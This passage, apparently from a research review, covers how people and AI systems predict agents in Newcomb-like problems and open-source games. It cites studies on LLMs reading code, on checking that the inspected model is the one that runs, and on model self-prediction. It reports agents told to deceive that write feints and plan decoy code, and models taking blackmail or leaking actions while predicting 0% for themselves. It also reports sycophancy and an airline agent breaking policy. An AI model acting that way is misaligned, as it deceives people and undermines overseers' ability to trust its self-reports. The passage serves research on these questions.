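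This suggests that knowing what people want is more useful for predicting them than a description of how they think. It doesn't show that decision procedures are irrelevant, because a page of prose about someone's thinking style is far from a procedure a predictor could run. Almost all of the gain from values also came from questions about whether the person would buy a product at a given price, where budget and tastes matter. In Newcomb's problem, nearly everybody wants more money, so one-boxers and two-boxers differ mainly in how they reason. A profile of reasoning might help more there, but Ye and colleagues didn't include a question like Newcomb's.

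### Guessing a blogger's answer to Newcomb's problem

In 2026 a blogger asked three AI models to predict his own choice in Newcomb's problem. He is involved in the effective altruism and rationalist communities, two overlapping groups in which FDT is well known, but as far as he remembered he had never written publicly about the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 gave an 80% chance that he would one-box, 10% that he would two-box and 10% for some other answer. It based this on his involvement in those communities and a link he had once posted to a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT. ChatGPT put the chance of one-boxing at 70% to 80%, also on circumstantial evidence. Gemini predicted one-boxing too, but it cited a nonexistent post in which he supposedly criticised causal decision theory, and gave a broken link to it. He does believe in one-boxing, so all three predictions were right.

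The trial shows that a language model can reach the right answer from public traces that don't state the person's view, but it is very weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts are. The three models drew on much the same background, so their agreement is little more evidence than a single success. If 80% of people with his connections one-box, a predictor that forecast one-boxing for all of them would have had an 80% chance of being right about him. A predictor that read each person perfectly would have been certain to be right, so the correct forecast is only 1.25 times as likely under the perfect predictor. He also reported what he thinks one should do, and did not make the choice himself.

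Community membership was enough because opinions on the puzzle differ so much between groups. Among philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, there were 0.8 one-boxers for every two-boxer. Claude gave odds of 8 to 1 that the blogger would one-box. Starting from the survey ratio, those odds require one-boxers to be ten times as likely as two-boxers to have connections like his, which is plausible for the community in which FDT originated. But this is group-based prediction, like predicting from nationality. If he had been one of the community's two-boxers, the same traces would have led Claude to make the same forecast, and it would have been wrong.

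A better test would cover a hundred members of the community, including known two-boxers, and would hide everything they had written about the puzzle. A model that gave each of them an 80% chance of one-boxing might be right on average, but its forecasts would not distinguish one member from another. The test should also check the reasons a model gives, because someone who saw only Gemini's forecast would not have noticed that its main evidence was invented.

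The blogger can't repeat his trial, because his answer is now public. He thinks it may be important for one-boxers to be predictable, and publishing his view makes him easier to predict. But once counterparties read such statements, two-boxers also have a reason to publish them. If two-boxers publish essays in favour of one-boxing as often as one-boxers do, such an essay is no longer evidence that its author one-boxes.

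Older records, and those people leave incidentally, are harder to fake. When the blogger posted his link, he had little reason to think a predictor would use it, and taking part in a community for years takes more effort than writing an essay. Such a history may be much easier for an AI agent to produce, since it can write years' worth of posts in an afternoon, but it can't backdate them on a site it doesn't control.

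### People who think an AI has predicted them

In all of these studies the forecast had no effect on the person. In Newcomb's problem the agent knows about the predictor, and that knowledge can change the choice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) examines this in four online studies with 1,305 people. In the studies that used boxes, Box A always held $1, and Box B held $3 if the predictor had forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The researchers told participants that an AI had already made its forecast, but not how accurate the AI was. No algorithm actually predicted anything. In the first study, for example, the supposed AI forecast was one-boxing for everybody.

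| Study | One-boxed with an AI predictor | One-boxed in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 26% (random wheel) |
| 2, without interaction | 45% | 15% (random generator) |
| 2, with interaction | 42% | 15% (random generator) |
| 3, imaginary situations | 27% | 11% (no predictor) |

Across the first two studies, an AI predictor multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). A person's choice is not evidence about the result of a random device such as a spinning wheel, so the groups with a random device show how many people take one box for other reasons, including confusion.

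In the second study, a bot chatted with participants, asking about a recent purchase, luck and regret, then announced that it knew what they would do next. The chat had no measurable effect, so just telling people that an AI had predicted them was enough. In the third study, which described situations such as a job search, 37% made the equivalent of the one-box choice when the predictor was a human expert, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

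The sure dollar is a third of the larger prize, so by Lewis's formula EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above 2/3. In the second study, participants who had an AI predictor expected it to be right about 62% of the time on average. At that accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14, so even EDT recommends two-boxing to someone who holds the average belief.

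An average can hide very different individual beliefs. If 42% of participants thought the AI was 80% accurate and the rest thought it was no better than a coin flip, the average would be 62.6%, and EDT would recommend one-boxing only to those 42%. But one-boxers would then have much more faith in the AI than two-boxers, and Naito and Shirado found no significant difference in faith between the two groups. Many one-boxers therefore probably assumed an accuracy too low to justify their choice.

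The question also asked participants only how often the AI would predict the choice they had made, not how often it would have been right had they chosen differently. A one-boxer might think that the AI predicts one-boxing for 62% of people whatever they choose, in which case EDT recommends taking both boxes. To see whether one-boxers were following EDT, the researchers would have to ask each participant for both estimates.

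Naito and Shirado think that beliefs about accuracy are only part of the explanation. In their view, one-boxers also treat what they expect to do as binding, so they consider only the outcomes in which forecast and choice match. Two-boxers can trust the predictor just as much and still treat their final choice as open. Participants' written reasons fit this account but don't rule out simpler ones, such as a habit of going along with the AI.

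### Forecasts that become accurate because people respond to them

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the AI's forecast after each one. The AI forecast one-boxing every time for about half of them and two-boxing every time for the others. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although its forecasts never changed.

The improvement came from the people for whom the AI always forecast two-boxing. Whenever they took only Box B, it was empty and they earned nothing, so more and more of them took both boxes. By the last round only 31% were one-boxing, which made the forecast right about 69% of the time. In the other group, one-boxing stayed roughly level. Participants there who took only Box B earned $3 and saw a correct forecast each time, so they had little reason to try taking both boxes, which would have paid $4.

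Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for a prediction that brings about the outcome it predicts. The AI had no accuracy under deviation, because its forecast was fixed and anyone who departed from it would have proved it wrong. Someone who saw only the scores might still conclude that the AI was learning to read people.

Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of how much of the accuracy came from people's response to the forecast. The overall figure implies that about 49% of the one-boxing group one-boxed in the last round, so a secret forecast that they would two-box, with their boxes left unchanged, would have been right about 51% of the time. The same forecast was right about 69% of the time for people who found Box B empty and learned why, so acting on the forecast and revealing it added about 18 points. A fair test of a predictor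 would seal its forecasts and fill the boxes at random, so that people's response to what it does can't raise its accuracy.

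## Experiments in which language models read programs

Unlike a person's decision procedure, a program's can be read in its code. FairBot and similar programs can use an opponent's code only if they can prove something about it. A language model can read almost any program and forecast its behavior without a proof, and researchers have tested how often such forecasts are right.

### Predicting cooperation from code

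*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduced a test called SPARC. Each model read 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The programs come from a public library and average 76 lines. The researchers ran the programs to find the right answers.

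| Model | Original code | Class names masked | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, with written reasoning | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1, answering at once | 78.4% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Mistral Small, with written reasoning | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

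The first two models reason before every answer. The others did better when the researchers asked them to reason step by step, which makes sense if they were following the code from round to round. For example, a program that cooperates at first may have a rule that makes it defect in the eighth round. A predictor that always gave the more common answer would score at least 50%, and possibly much more, so all these scores need comparing with that baseline.

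The models were significantly less accurate on the 85 programs that use randomness. Some of those errors are unavoidable. A program that defects at random 7% of the time will cooperate for all ten rounds in 48% of runs, so even a model that understands the code perfectly can do little better than guess whether it will defect in a given run.

A model could also score well without following the code. For example, a model that sees the name "TitForTat" can recall that tit for tat never defects first. That would be group-based prediction with the name as the cue, and it would fail on a program with the same name but different rules. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore removed the comments and masked the class names, and in the hardest version they replaced every name with a meaningless string. The best models lost only a few points. Since scrambling the names leaves the procedure unchanged, these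 models must have based their predictions mostly on the procedure.

The models may still have recognised a familiar program by its structure, since the library is public and probably in their training data. A stricter test would change one line of such a program so that it defects in the eighth round, and check whether the forecast changes too.

### Longer programs and misleading names

The models in SPARC are old by late 2026. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models the harder task of deciding whether a program will stop on every possible input. Turing proved that no program can always answer this correctly, but the 2,328 programs in the test came from a competition for verification software and were not written to defeat a language model. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on programs that always stop and 0.97 on programs that can run forever, where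 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Replacing the names in the programs with neutral ones made no difference, but scores fell as programs got longer.

When GPT-5 correctly said that a program could run forever, it gave a valid proof only 41% of the time. Part of the difficulty was the required format, a graph of the endless run. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid graph 80% of the time and identified exactly which inputs cause the endless run 87% of the time. The gap between correct forecasts and valid proofs has probably narrowed since, given that AI agents wrote most of Duclaux and colleagues' computer-checked proofs.

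Misleading names confuse language models more than meaningless ones do. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested how well small models predict the output of short programs. The best model was right 63.8% of the time with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading ones. Students who did the same task in an earlier study scored 40%, 39% and 38%, so the names hardly affected them. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) found that models' descriptions of code drift towards what misleading names suggest. Both studies used small or old models, and stronger ones may be harder to fool. Still, a vendor who wanted Tolliver to look cooperative would do better to give its functions friendly names than to scramble the names.

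### Strategies written in prose

A language model can also read a strategy written in ordinary English. In Glass (2026), *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, one player either splits a sum equally with another or keeps it all, after reading the other's written strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read nine such strategies and decided what each would do when facing each of the nine. Two other leading models agreed with it on 96% and 98% of the 81 decisions, and with each other on 94%.

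One strategy, called Mirror, shares only with players that would share with it. When it meets its own copy, sharing and keeping are both consistent with the text, and the models chose sharing. FairBot relies on Löb's theorem to reach the same result, but Mirror's result depends on how the model reading it resolves the ambiguity. The model's verdict alone determines what each player does, so a strategy document can't misdescribe its player's behaviour, whereas Tolliver's vendor could publish a generous strategy and run something else.

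### Programs that models write for each other

Reading an opponent's code used to be so difficult that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament ignored it and played at random, according to Glass. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the language model Kimi K2 write programs for two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gets one point for every coin they take, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

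Each contest had ten stages. At each stage, each agent saw the other's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so cooperatively, and others to mislead their opponent where that would help.

GPT-4o then classified the programs, using the private plans behind them as well. Cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures against exploitation. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they used feints (programs written mainly to mislead) with any frequency. Payoff-maximisers mixed exploitation with defence. After the first stage, only 9.9% of programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

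The deceptive agents scored little more than their opponents, most likely because misleading code matters only if the opponent relies on the code. Programs read their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, while the agents adapted to what had happened in earlier stages. Misleading code doesn't change the score a program produces, so an opponent that adapts to scores can still respond to it.

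In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned to work out its opponent's next move and choose the best reply, and to hide this behind a decoy function and a comment calling the program a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". But the instructions for writing the code forbade comments, and the finished program left out the decoy as well, so anyone who read it could see the calculation. The program also assumed that the opponent would keep its previous rule, so its forecasts could be wrong if the opponent rewrote its own program at the next stage.

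Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested which agents would last by running population simulations like those of Duclaux and colleagues. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. These labels describe the agents' instructions. Agents told to deceive may often have played something close to tit for tat, since programs in this game became simpler over time and settled on reciprocity.

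In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that cooperate with opponents whose code looks similar to their own, whereas CliqueBot requires an exact match. Pairs of independently written programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions suggested tit for tat as a fallback, which could explain much of this cooperation, and no opponent tried to imitate the code and then defect.

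In *CodeClash* (2025), where models compete by writing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened its opponent's code in 99.3% of rounds and GPT-5 in 12.8%, but models that inspected code more often had no clear advantage.

### Why a network's weights are harder to read

All of these programs have their rules written in code. Suppose instead that Tolliver's choices come from a neural network with nine billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The code that runs the network is short, and it multiplies and adds numbers in the same fixed order for any network with that layout. Whether Tolliver cooperates depends on the weights, but no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "cooperate if the other player will". Tolliver can therefore be fully transparent in Gauthier's sense of having nothing hidden, and still be unpredictable to anyone who doesn't run the network.

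Most methods for understanding neural networks require running them, because they use activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes as it processes an input. The alternative is to give a language model only the weights, as text. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes this as closer to reading a program than to observing a computation.

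The clearest success using weights alone is a mathematical result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, presents a method for estimating a simple network's average output from its weights, with less computation than running it on many random inputs. This could eventually help with rare behaviour. If a network misbehaves on one input in a million, a thousand random tests have only a 0.1% chance of detecting it. But the method applies to wide networks with random weights, which haven't been trained and don't yet have anything like a policy.

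### Forecasting from activations

Researchers can already forecast a trained model's behaviour from its activations, but they have to run the model on at least part of the input. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues studied four open models and six behaviours, including refusing a request and flattering the user. They ran each prompt ten times, and between 23% and 88% of prompts led to more than one outcome, depending on the model and behaviour. In one case, the model complied 70% of the time after beginning its reasoning with "Okay" and 40% after beginning with "Alright". Even an exact copy of the model would need the same random numbers to predict a single choice.

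The researchers then trained a probe, a simple formula that takes activations as input, to estimate after every sentence the chance of each behaviour. It correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases. These figures include forecasts made late in the response, when the outcome is often nearly settled.

Forecasting what a model will do before it has written anything is harder if it will reason at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses activations from before the model starts writing to predict whether it will solve a problem. In one setting with long reasoning, a linear probe ranked a success above a failure 64% of the time and a more flexible probe did so 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Activations this early may contain little information about later output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds signs that a model has already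 chosen a later word in tasks such as rhyming, but not in general text.

Some of this signal is about the prompt and has little to do with the model. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained forecasters on up to 500,000 prompts to predict an answer's average activations before its first word was written. The forecasts also ranked prompts by how much a model's answers would vary, with a correlation of 0.83 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.61 on a collection chosen for strange behaviour. But activations from an older model, Qwen2.5, predicted the answers of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own activations did. A forecaster that reads only Qwen2.5 has no accuracy under deviation, because its forecast would stay the same if someone retrained Gemma 4 to respond differently.

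Starting from the target's own weights may help more. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) copied a target model's weights and trained the copy to forecast how likely the target was to repeat an answer and which parts of the question the answer depended on. After reading one example of the target's reasoning, the copy made better forecasts than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did from the same text, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Forecasters that started from random weights did worse, but random weights contain no knowledge of language, so this comparison doesn't show that the target's weights are a better starting point than those of any other trained model.

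### Checking that the inspected system is the one that runs

Suppose a seller has inspected Tolliver's network and expects it to cooperate. The seller still needs to know that the vendor will run that network and not another. Researchers have three main ways to check this.

With hardware attestation, a secure part of the chip signs a statement of what it has loaded. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that this works only on certain chips and moves trust to the chip's maker, whose keys and firmware must be sound.

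A checker can also rerun the model and compare the outputs. This requires the weights, the full input and the random seed, which customers of a closed model don't have. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that comparing outputs under the same seed detects a compressed version of a model almost perfectly within 300 tokens (words or parts of words). Methods that compare only activations are weaker, because a dishonest provider could write any text and then compute matching activations. A checker who reruns only a sample of outputs could miss a substitute model that differs only in rare cases.

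Cryptographic proofs require the least trust. In the scheme of *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), the publisher gives the weights to a trusted registrar before anyone uses the model. The registrar publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the publisher to those exact weights. Each later output comes with a proof that the registered weights produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer can check it without seeing the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) builds such proofs for a large DeepSeek model from many small pieces, and the size of the final proof doesn't depend on that of the model.

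The main obstacle is the time full proofs take, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) puts at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. Its own method takes milliseconds because it checks only a random sample of the computation. The method relies on different models leaving measurably different traces, so it presumably offers less protection against a substitute that closely resembles the original. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the four vendors it studied offers zero-knowledge proofs, and rates such proofs as still needing research. Another problem is that full proofs cover a version of the model that uses simplified arithmetic. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the real model can diverge from this version in long outputs, and an honest provider then can't produce a proof.

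Even an exact proof that took little computation would arrive with Tolliver's choice, too late for a seller who had to act on a forecast. The seller could solve this by announcing that it will accept only choices that carry a valid proof, so that the vendor could no longer gain by switching networks. But a proof that hides the input would still be valid if the vendor had added a secret instruction to defect, so the seller also needs proof of the input.

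## Experiments in which language models predict language models

A seller who can't inspect the network behind Tolliver can still ask Tolliver what it would do (self-prediction), or ask another language model to predict what Tolliver would do (cross-prediction). If a model predicts its own behaviour more accurately than another model with the same data does, it has privileged access, meaning it can use information about its own workings that an outside observer can't.

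Most recent evidence is against privileged access for the kinds of behaviour a seller would care about. In the broadest test, models predicted themselves no better than they predicted AI agents in general, and the average behaviour of other models was the best predictor of a model's behaviour.

### Scoring a forecast of a tendency

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried 15 ways of predicting how language models behave in nine tests. They used nine models from six developers and ran three of them (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without reasoning, for twelve versions in all.

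Each test measures how often a model does something under different conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly and the user then insists on a different answer. The conditions are academic subjects, and a predictor has to estimate how often the model abandons its correct answers in each one.

The main score is the correlation r between the predicted and measured rates. It is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together, 0 when they have no such relationship and −1 when one rises as the other falls. If a model abandons 10%, 30% and 50% of its correct answers in three subjects, a forecast of 0%, 10% and 20% has a correlation of 1, although every figure is too low. A forecast of 30% for all three is right on average but scores 0, because it doesn't distinguish between the subjects. The score therefore measures how well a forecast identifies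 where a model will misbehave, and Blandfort and Pawar check separately whether the predicted rates are too high or too low.

Even a perfect predictor would score below 1, because the measured rates contain random error. Suppose a model's true rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across subjects. Measuring each rate with only 20 questions adds an error with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is then 225 for the real differences and about 105 for the error, so the real differences make up 68% of the total. A predictor that knew every true rate would have a correlation of √0.68, or 0.83, with the measured rates, and this maximum is called the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it for each model on each test, and left out cases where random error outweighed the real differences.

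### Asking a model about itself

The table gives the average correlation for eight of the methods. The outside analyst was an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Information available | Who predicts, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
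| The model's record in other conditions | An outside analyst, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody; the forecast is their average | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself did not. When models could see the exact questions, they did as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" as when asked about themselves (difference −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.03). Their answers about themselves correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27).

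The analyst's higher score might mean only that Claude Sonnet 4 is better at reading records. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had six models read one another's records as well as their own. The models predicted themselves with a correlation of 0.24 and the others with one of 0.25, so the useful information was in the record, and being the model that produced it gave no advantage.

A model that is asked about AI agents in general might imagine itself, and so predict its own behaviour. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the instructions so that the word "you" never appeared before the question. On their development data, the general question then scored 0.38 and the question about the model itself 0.37. The rewriting can't completely rule out self-simulation, because the model still reads the test items. But if the model had been simulating itself, its predictions should have fitted its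 own behaviour much better than that of other agents.

Models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they saw only a description and by 9 points when they saw the exact questions. One test used scenarios in which a model can use blackmail, leak documents or let someone die. Models that had read the whole scenario still almost always predicted a rate of 0% for themselves, although some took the harmful action in up to 85% of trials.

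More capable models didn't do detectably better. On the four tests suited to the comparison, the leading models' reports from a description scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models' (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible. Developers have since released stronger models. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of how AI assistants behave from text about them, and that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

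### Why the average of other models predicts best

The winning method predicts a model's rate in each condition by averaging the other models' measured rates, without any data from the model itself. It has an advantage because those rates come from the very conditions it has to predict. The analyst was given behaviour only from other conditions, and a model shown the exact questions was given no behaviour at all. Blandfort and Pawar therefore use the group average to measure how much of a model's behaviour is specific to that model, not as a standard that self-prediction has to meet.

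Let r be the correlation between a model's rates and the group average, and let c be the noise ceiling. The group average then accounts for a share (r/c)² of the real variation in the model's rates, and the model-specific share is

1 − (r/c)².

On a knowledge test the model-specific share is about 0.04, so the group average reaches about 98% of the ceiling. The subjects that one model finds hard are hard for the others too. Averaging also evens out the random error and the quirks of individual models. The results vary widely between tests:

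| Test | Group average | Self-prediction from exact questions | Model-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Knowledge of academic subjects | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Airline agent passes the customer to a human | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Demographic bias in decisions | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
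| Airline agent breaks company policy | −0.09 | 0.11 | about 0.97 |

The airline test is the closest to Tolliver's work. The model plays a booking agent with a policy of about 1,300 words and access to a reservation database. A simulated customer demands something that the policy forbids and keeps pushing, and nothing in the software stops the agent from giving in. Models differ in which requests they give in to, so the group average failed to predict what individual models would do. Self-prediction did little better, even though knowledge of its own tendencies could have helped a model. However, the model saw only the start of each conversation, and long conversations are hard for any predictor to forecast.

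The airline figures are also imprecise, because with only seven tasks, chance alone could easily move one model's correlation by 0.4. On Blandfort and Pawar's development tasks, the group average reached 0.32 for the smaller models. The failure may therefore be less complete than −0.09 suggests, but both figures are far below those for knowledge.

Self-prediction from the exact questions added a little to the accuracy of the group average. After controlling for the average, the correlation between self-prediction and behaviour was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20), mostly because of the tests of sycophancy and demographic bias. This extra accuracy may not come from self-knowledge, since a careful reading of a question could also reveal something that the average misses.

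A prediction based on the group average, like one based on a person's nationality, fails when an individual deviates from the group. If somebody retrained one model to break the airline's policy, the prediction for that model would stay the same.

Running the model should avoid this weakness, but it worked poorly when the situations were only similar to the real ones. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write new scenarios from a description of each test, then observed what each model did in them. Behaviour in these scenarios correlated only weakly with behaviour in the real tests, at 0.14 on average. The correlation was much higher for scenarios involving blackmail and other serious harm, at 0.56 against 0.30 for the group average, but it fell to 0.27 when GPT-5.5 could read the original prompts. GPT-5.5 then copied surface details, such as an email inbox, but seldom recreated the pressure that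 led models to misbehave.

### The dispute over privileged access

The case for privileged access began with *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a model to predict simple properties of the reply it would give to a prompt, such as its second word. They then trained a different model on the same data about the target model. If the data contained everything useful for the prediction, the two should have done equally well. In one comparison, the self-trained model was right 48.5% of the time and the cross-trained model 31.8%. In another, the figures were 49.4% and 36.6%. Self-trained models also continued to predict themselves well after the researchers changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of accuracy under deviation.

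Self-prediction lost its advantage on sycophancy, where it was right 74.5% of the time and cross-prediction 76.5%. Later papers seem to disagree about the result, but each describes it correctly for a different task. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites the study as showing that a model predicts itself better than an equally informed outsider. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites it as finding no privileged access when the question is whether a hint in the prompt affected the answer.

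*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to the comparison because two models with different training data or built-in tendencies may differ in how well they predict each other for reasons unrelated to introspection. For example, a model asked which animal it would name can give the first animal that comes up, which is probably the one it would have named. A second model predicting the first has to learn not to give its own most likely answer.

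Singh and colleagues also point out that a model may predict itself by simulating its own computation, which uses privileged access but doesn't require the model to represent its own states as such. Whether it does so matters for claims about introspection but hardly matters for prediction, since a model that simulates itself has a perfect copy to work with.

Karvonen and colleagues ran Binder's comparison on a wider range of behaviour. They had an AI agent look for unexpected responses to real users' prompts and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. A predictor receives the original prompt and response and predicts whether a given edit would change the behaviour. This is close to a test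 of accuracy under deviation, because predicting correctly requires identifying what the behaviour depends on.

They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 such questions about themselves, and separately on the same number of questions about each other. After training, each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model's behaviour, did about as well as all four trained models.

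In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), training also made models better at answering questions about themselves, but it didn't give them a consistent advantage over other models. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model. The one exception was the pair Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, where each model had an advantage in predicting how often an edit would change its own answer. Without such training, even leading models can fail to predict simple effects on their own answers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved an arithmetic problem whose answer is 623, and both predicted that adding a short misleading statement would not change their answer. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten.

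Other results favour privileged access. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama reached 71% of its final score on one measure of how well it described its own features, while Qwen3-8B, describing Llama's features, reached 35% of its lower final score. However, describing what an internal feature responds to is a different task from predicting one's own choices.

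Karvonen and colleagues note that Li's team, using the same pair of models, also found a self-prediction advantage when the question was whether a hint had affected an answer. They offer two possible reasons why their own result differs. The advantage may be fragile, or a model may have to learn its general habits before it can use any private information. Learning those habits takes more data when the questions are as varied as those in their experiment. Both models are small, so larger ones could behave differently.

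*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with no training in self-prediction predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, across tasks such as predicting the fifth word of a reply (p = 0.021). This is a weaker test than Binder's because the other models had no data about the target. A model could predict itself better just by giving its own natural answer, as in the example of the animal.

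Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. The model may have foreseen its choices, or being told to predict a considered choice may have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of a smaller model fits the second explanation, because the prediction prompt made that model spread its attention over more of the text.

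Singh and colleagues show that a model can easily pass a test of introspection by reading the input text instead of examining its own internal states. In an earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input words predicted the labels at least as well. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

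The strongest evidence for privileged access concerns small facts about a single reply. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its next reply rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its general tendencies hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a single reply leaves traces in the activations that produce it, which training can teach a model to report, while a tendency across many situations leaves no such trace in any one computation. They say researchers could test this hypothesis by examining the activations directly.

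A model's choice in Newcomb's problem is a single reply to a single prompt, so it may be among the easier things for the model to predict about itself. But if the model reasons for several pages before choosing, the choice may depend on reasoning it has not yet done.

### Training that changes the behaviour predicted

Training a model to predict itself changes the weights that determine its behaviour. The training data describe the model as it was before this training, so the model can learn to describe how it used to behave.

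Blandfort and Pawar measured this with questions in which a model can endorse a behaviour by answering either "yes" or "no". Some models endorse a behaviour more often when the endorsing answer is "yes", and the researchers trained four models on records of this gap in their own answers. Self-prediction improved in all four. In Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the gap itself had moved by about 27 percentage points, compared with 5 for Gemma 4, so measurements made before the training no longer described Llama accurately.

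The training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. On the test of demographic bias, Llama's self-reports improved by 0.22 after the training, but forecasts based on the group average also improved by 0.13, because Llama had become more typical. Only the remaining 0.09 of the gain in self-reports could reflect better self-knowledge.

A model's self-descriptions can stay accurate as its behaviour drifts. In Guo, Ruis and colleagues' *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model's explanations matched its new behaviour rather than its old behaviour as long as at least 70% of the training labels agreed with what it currently did. At 60% agreement, the explanations matched neither. The threshold comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and one task, so it may differ for other models and tasks.

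Researchers can also keep the behaviour nearly fixed. Karvonen and colleagues penalised Qwen3-8B during training whenever its ordinary responses moved away from those of the original model. The remaining change was about as small as the effect of storing the weights at lower precision. The penalty didn't improve the model's predictions, as we would expect if they relied on general patterns rather than introspection. Zeng and colleagues found no significant difference when they regularly updated the labels to match the changing model. The problem is therefore serious only when training changes behaviour a lot, as it did with Llama.

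### Endorsing one-boxing and taking one box

A predictor could try to identify which decision theory a model accepts, instead of predicting its choice in each situation separately. If the model accepts EDT or FDT and acts on it, knowing this would make it possible to predict its choices in many Newcomb-like problems.

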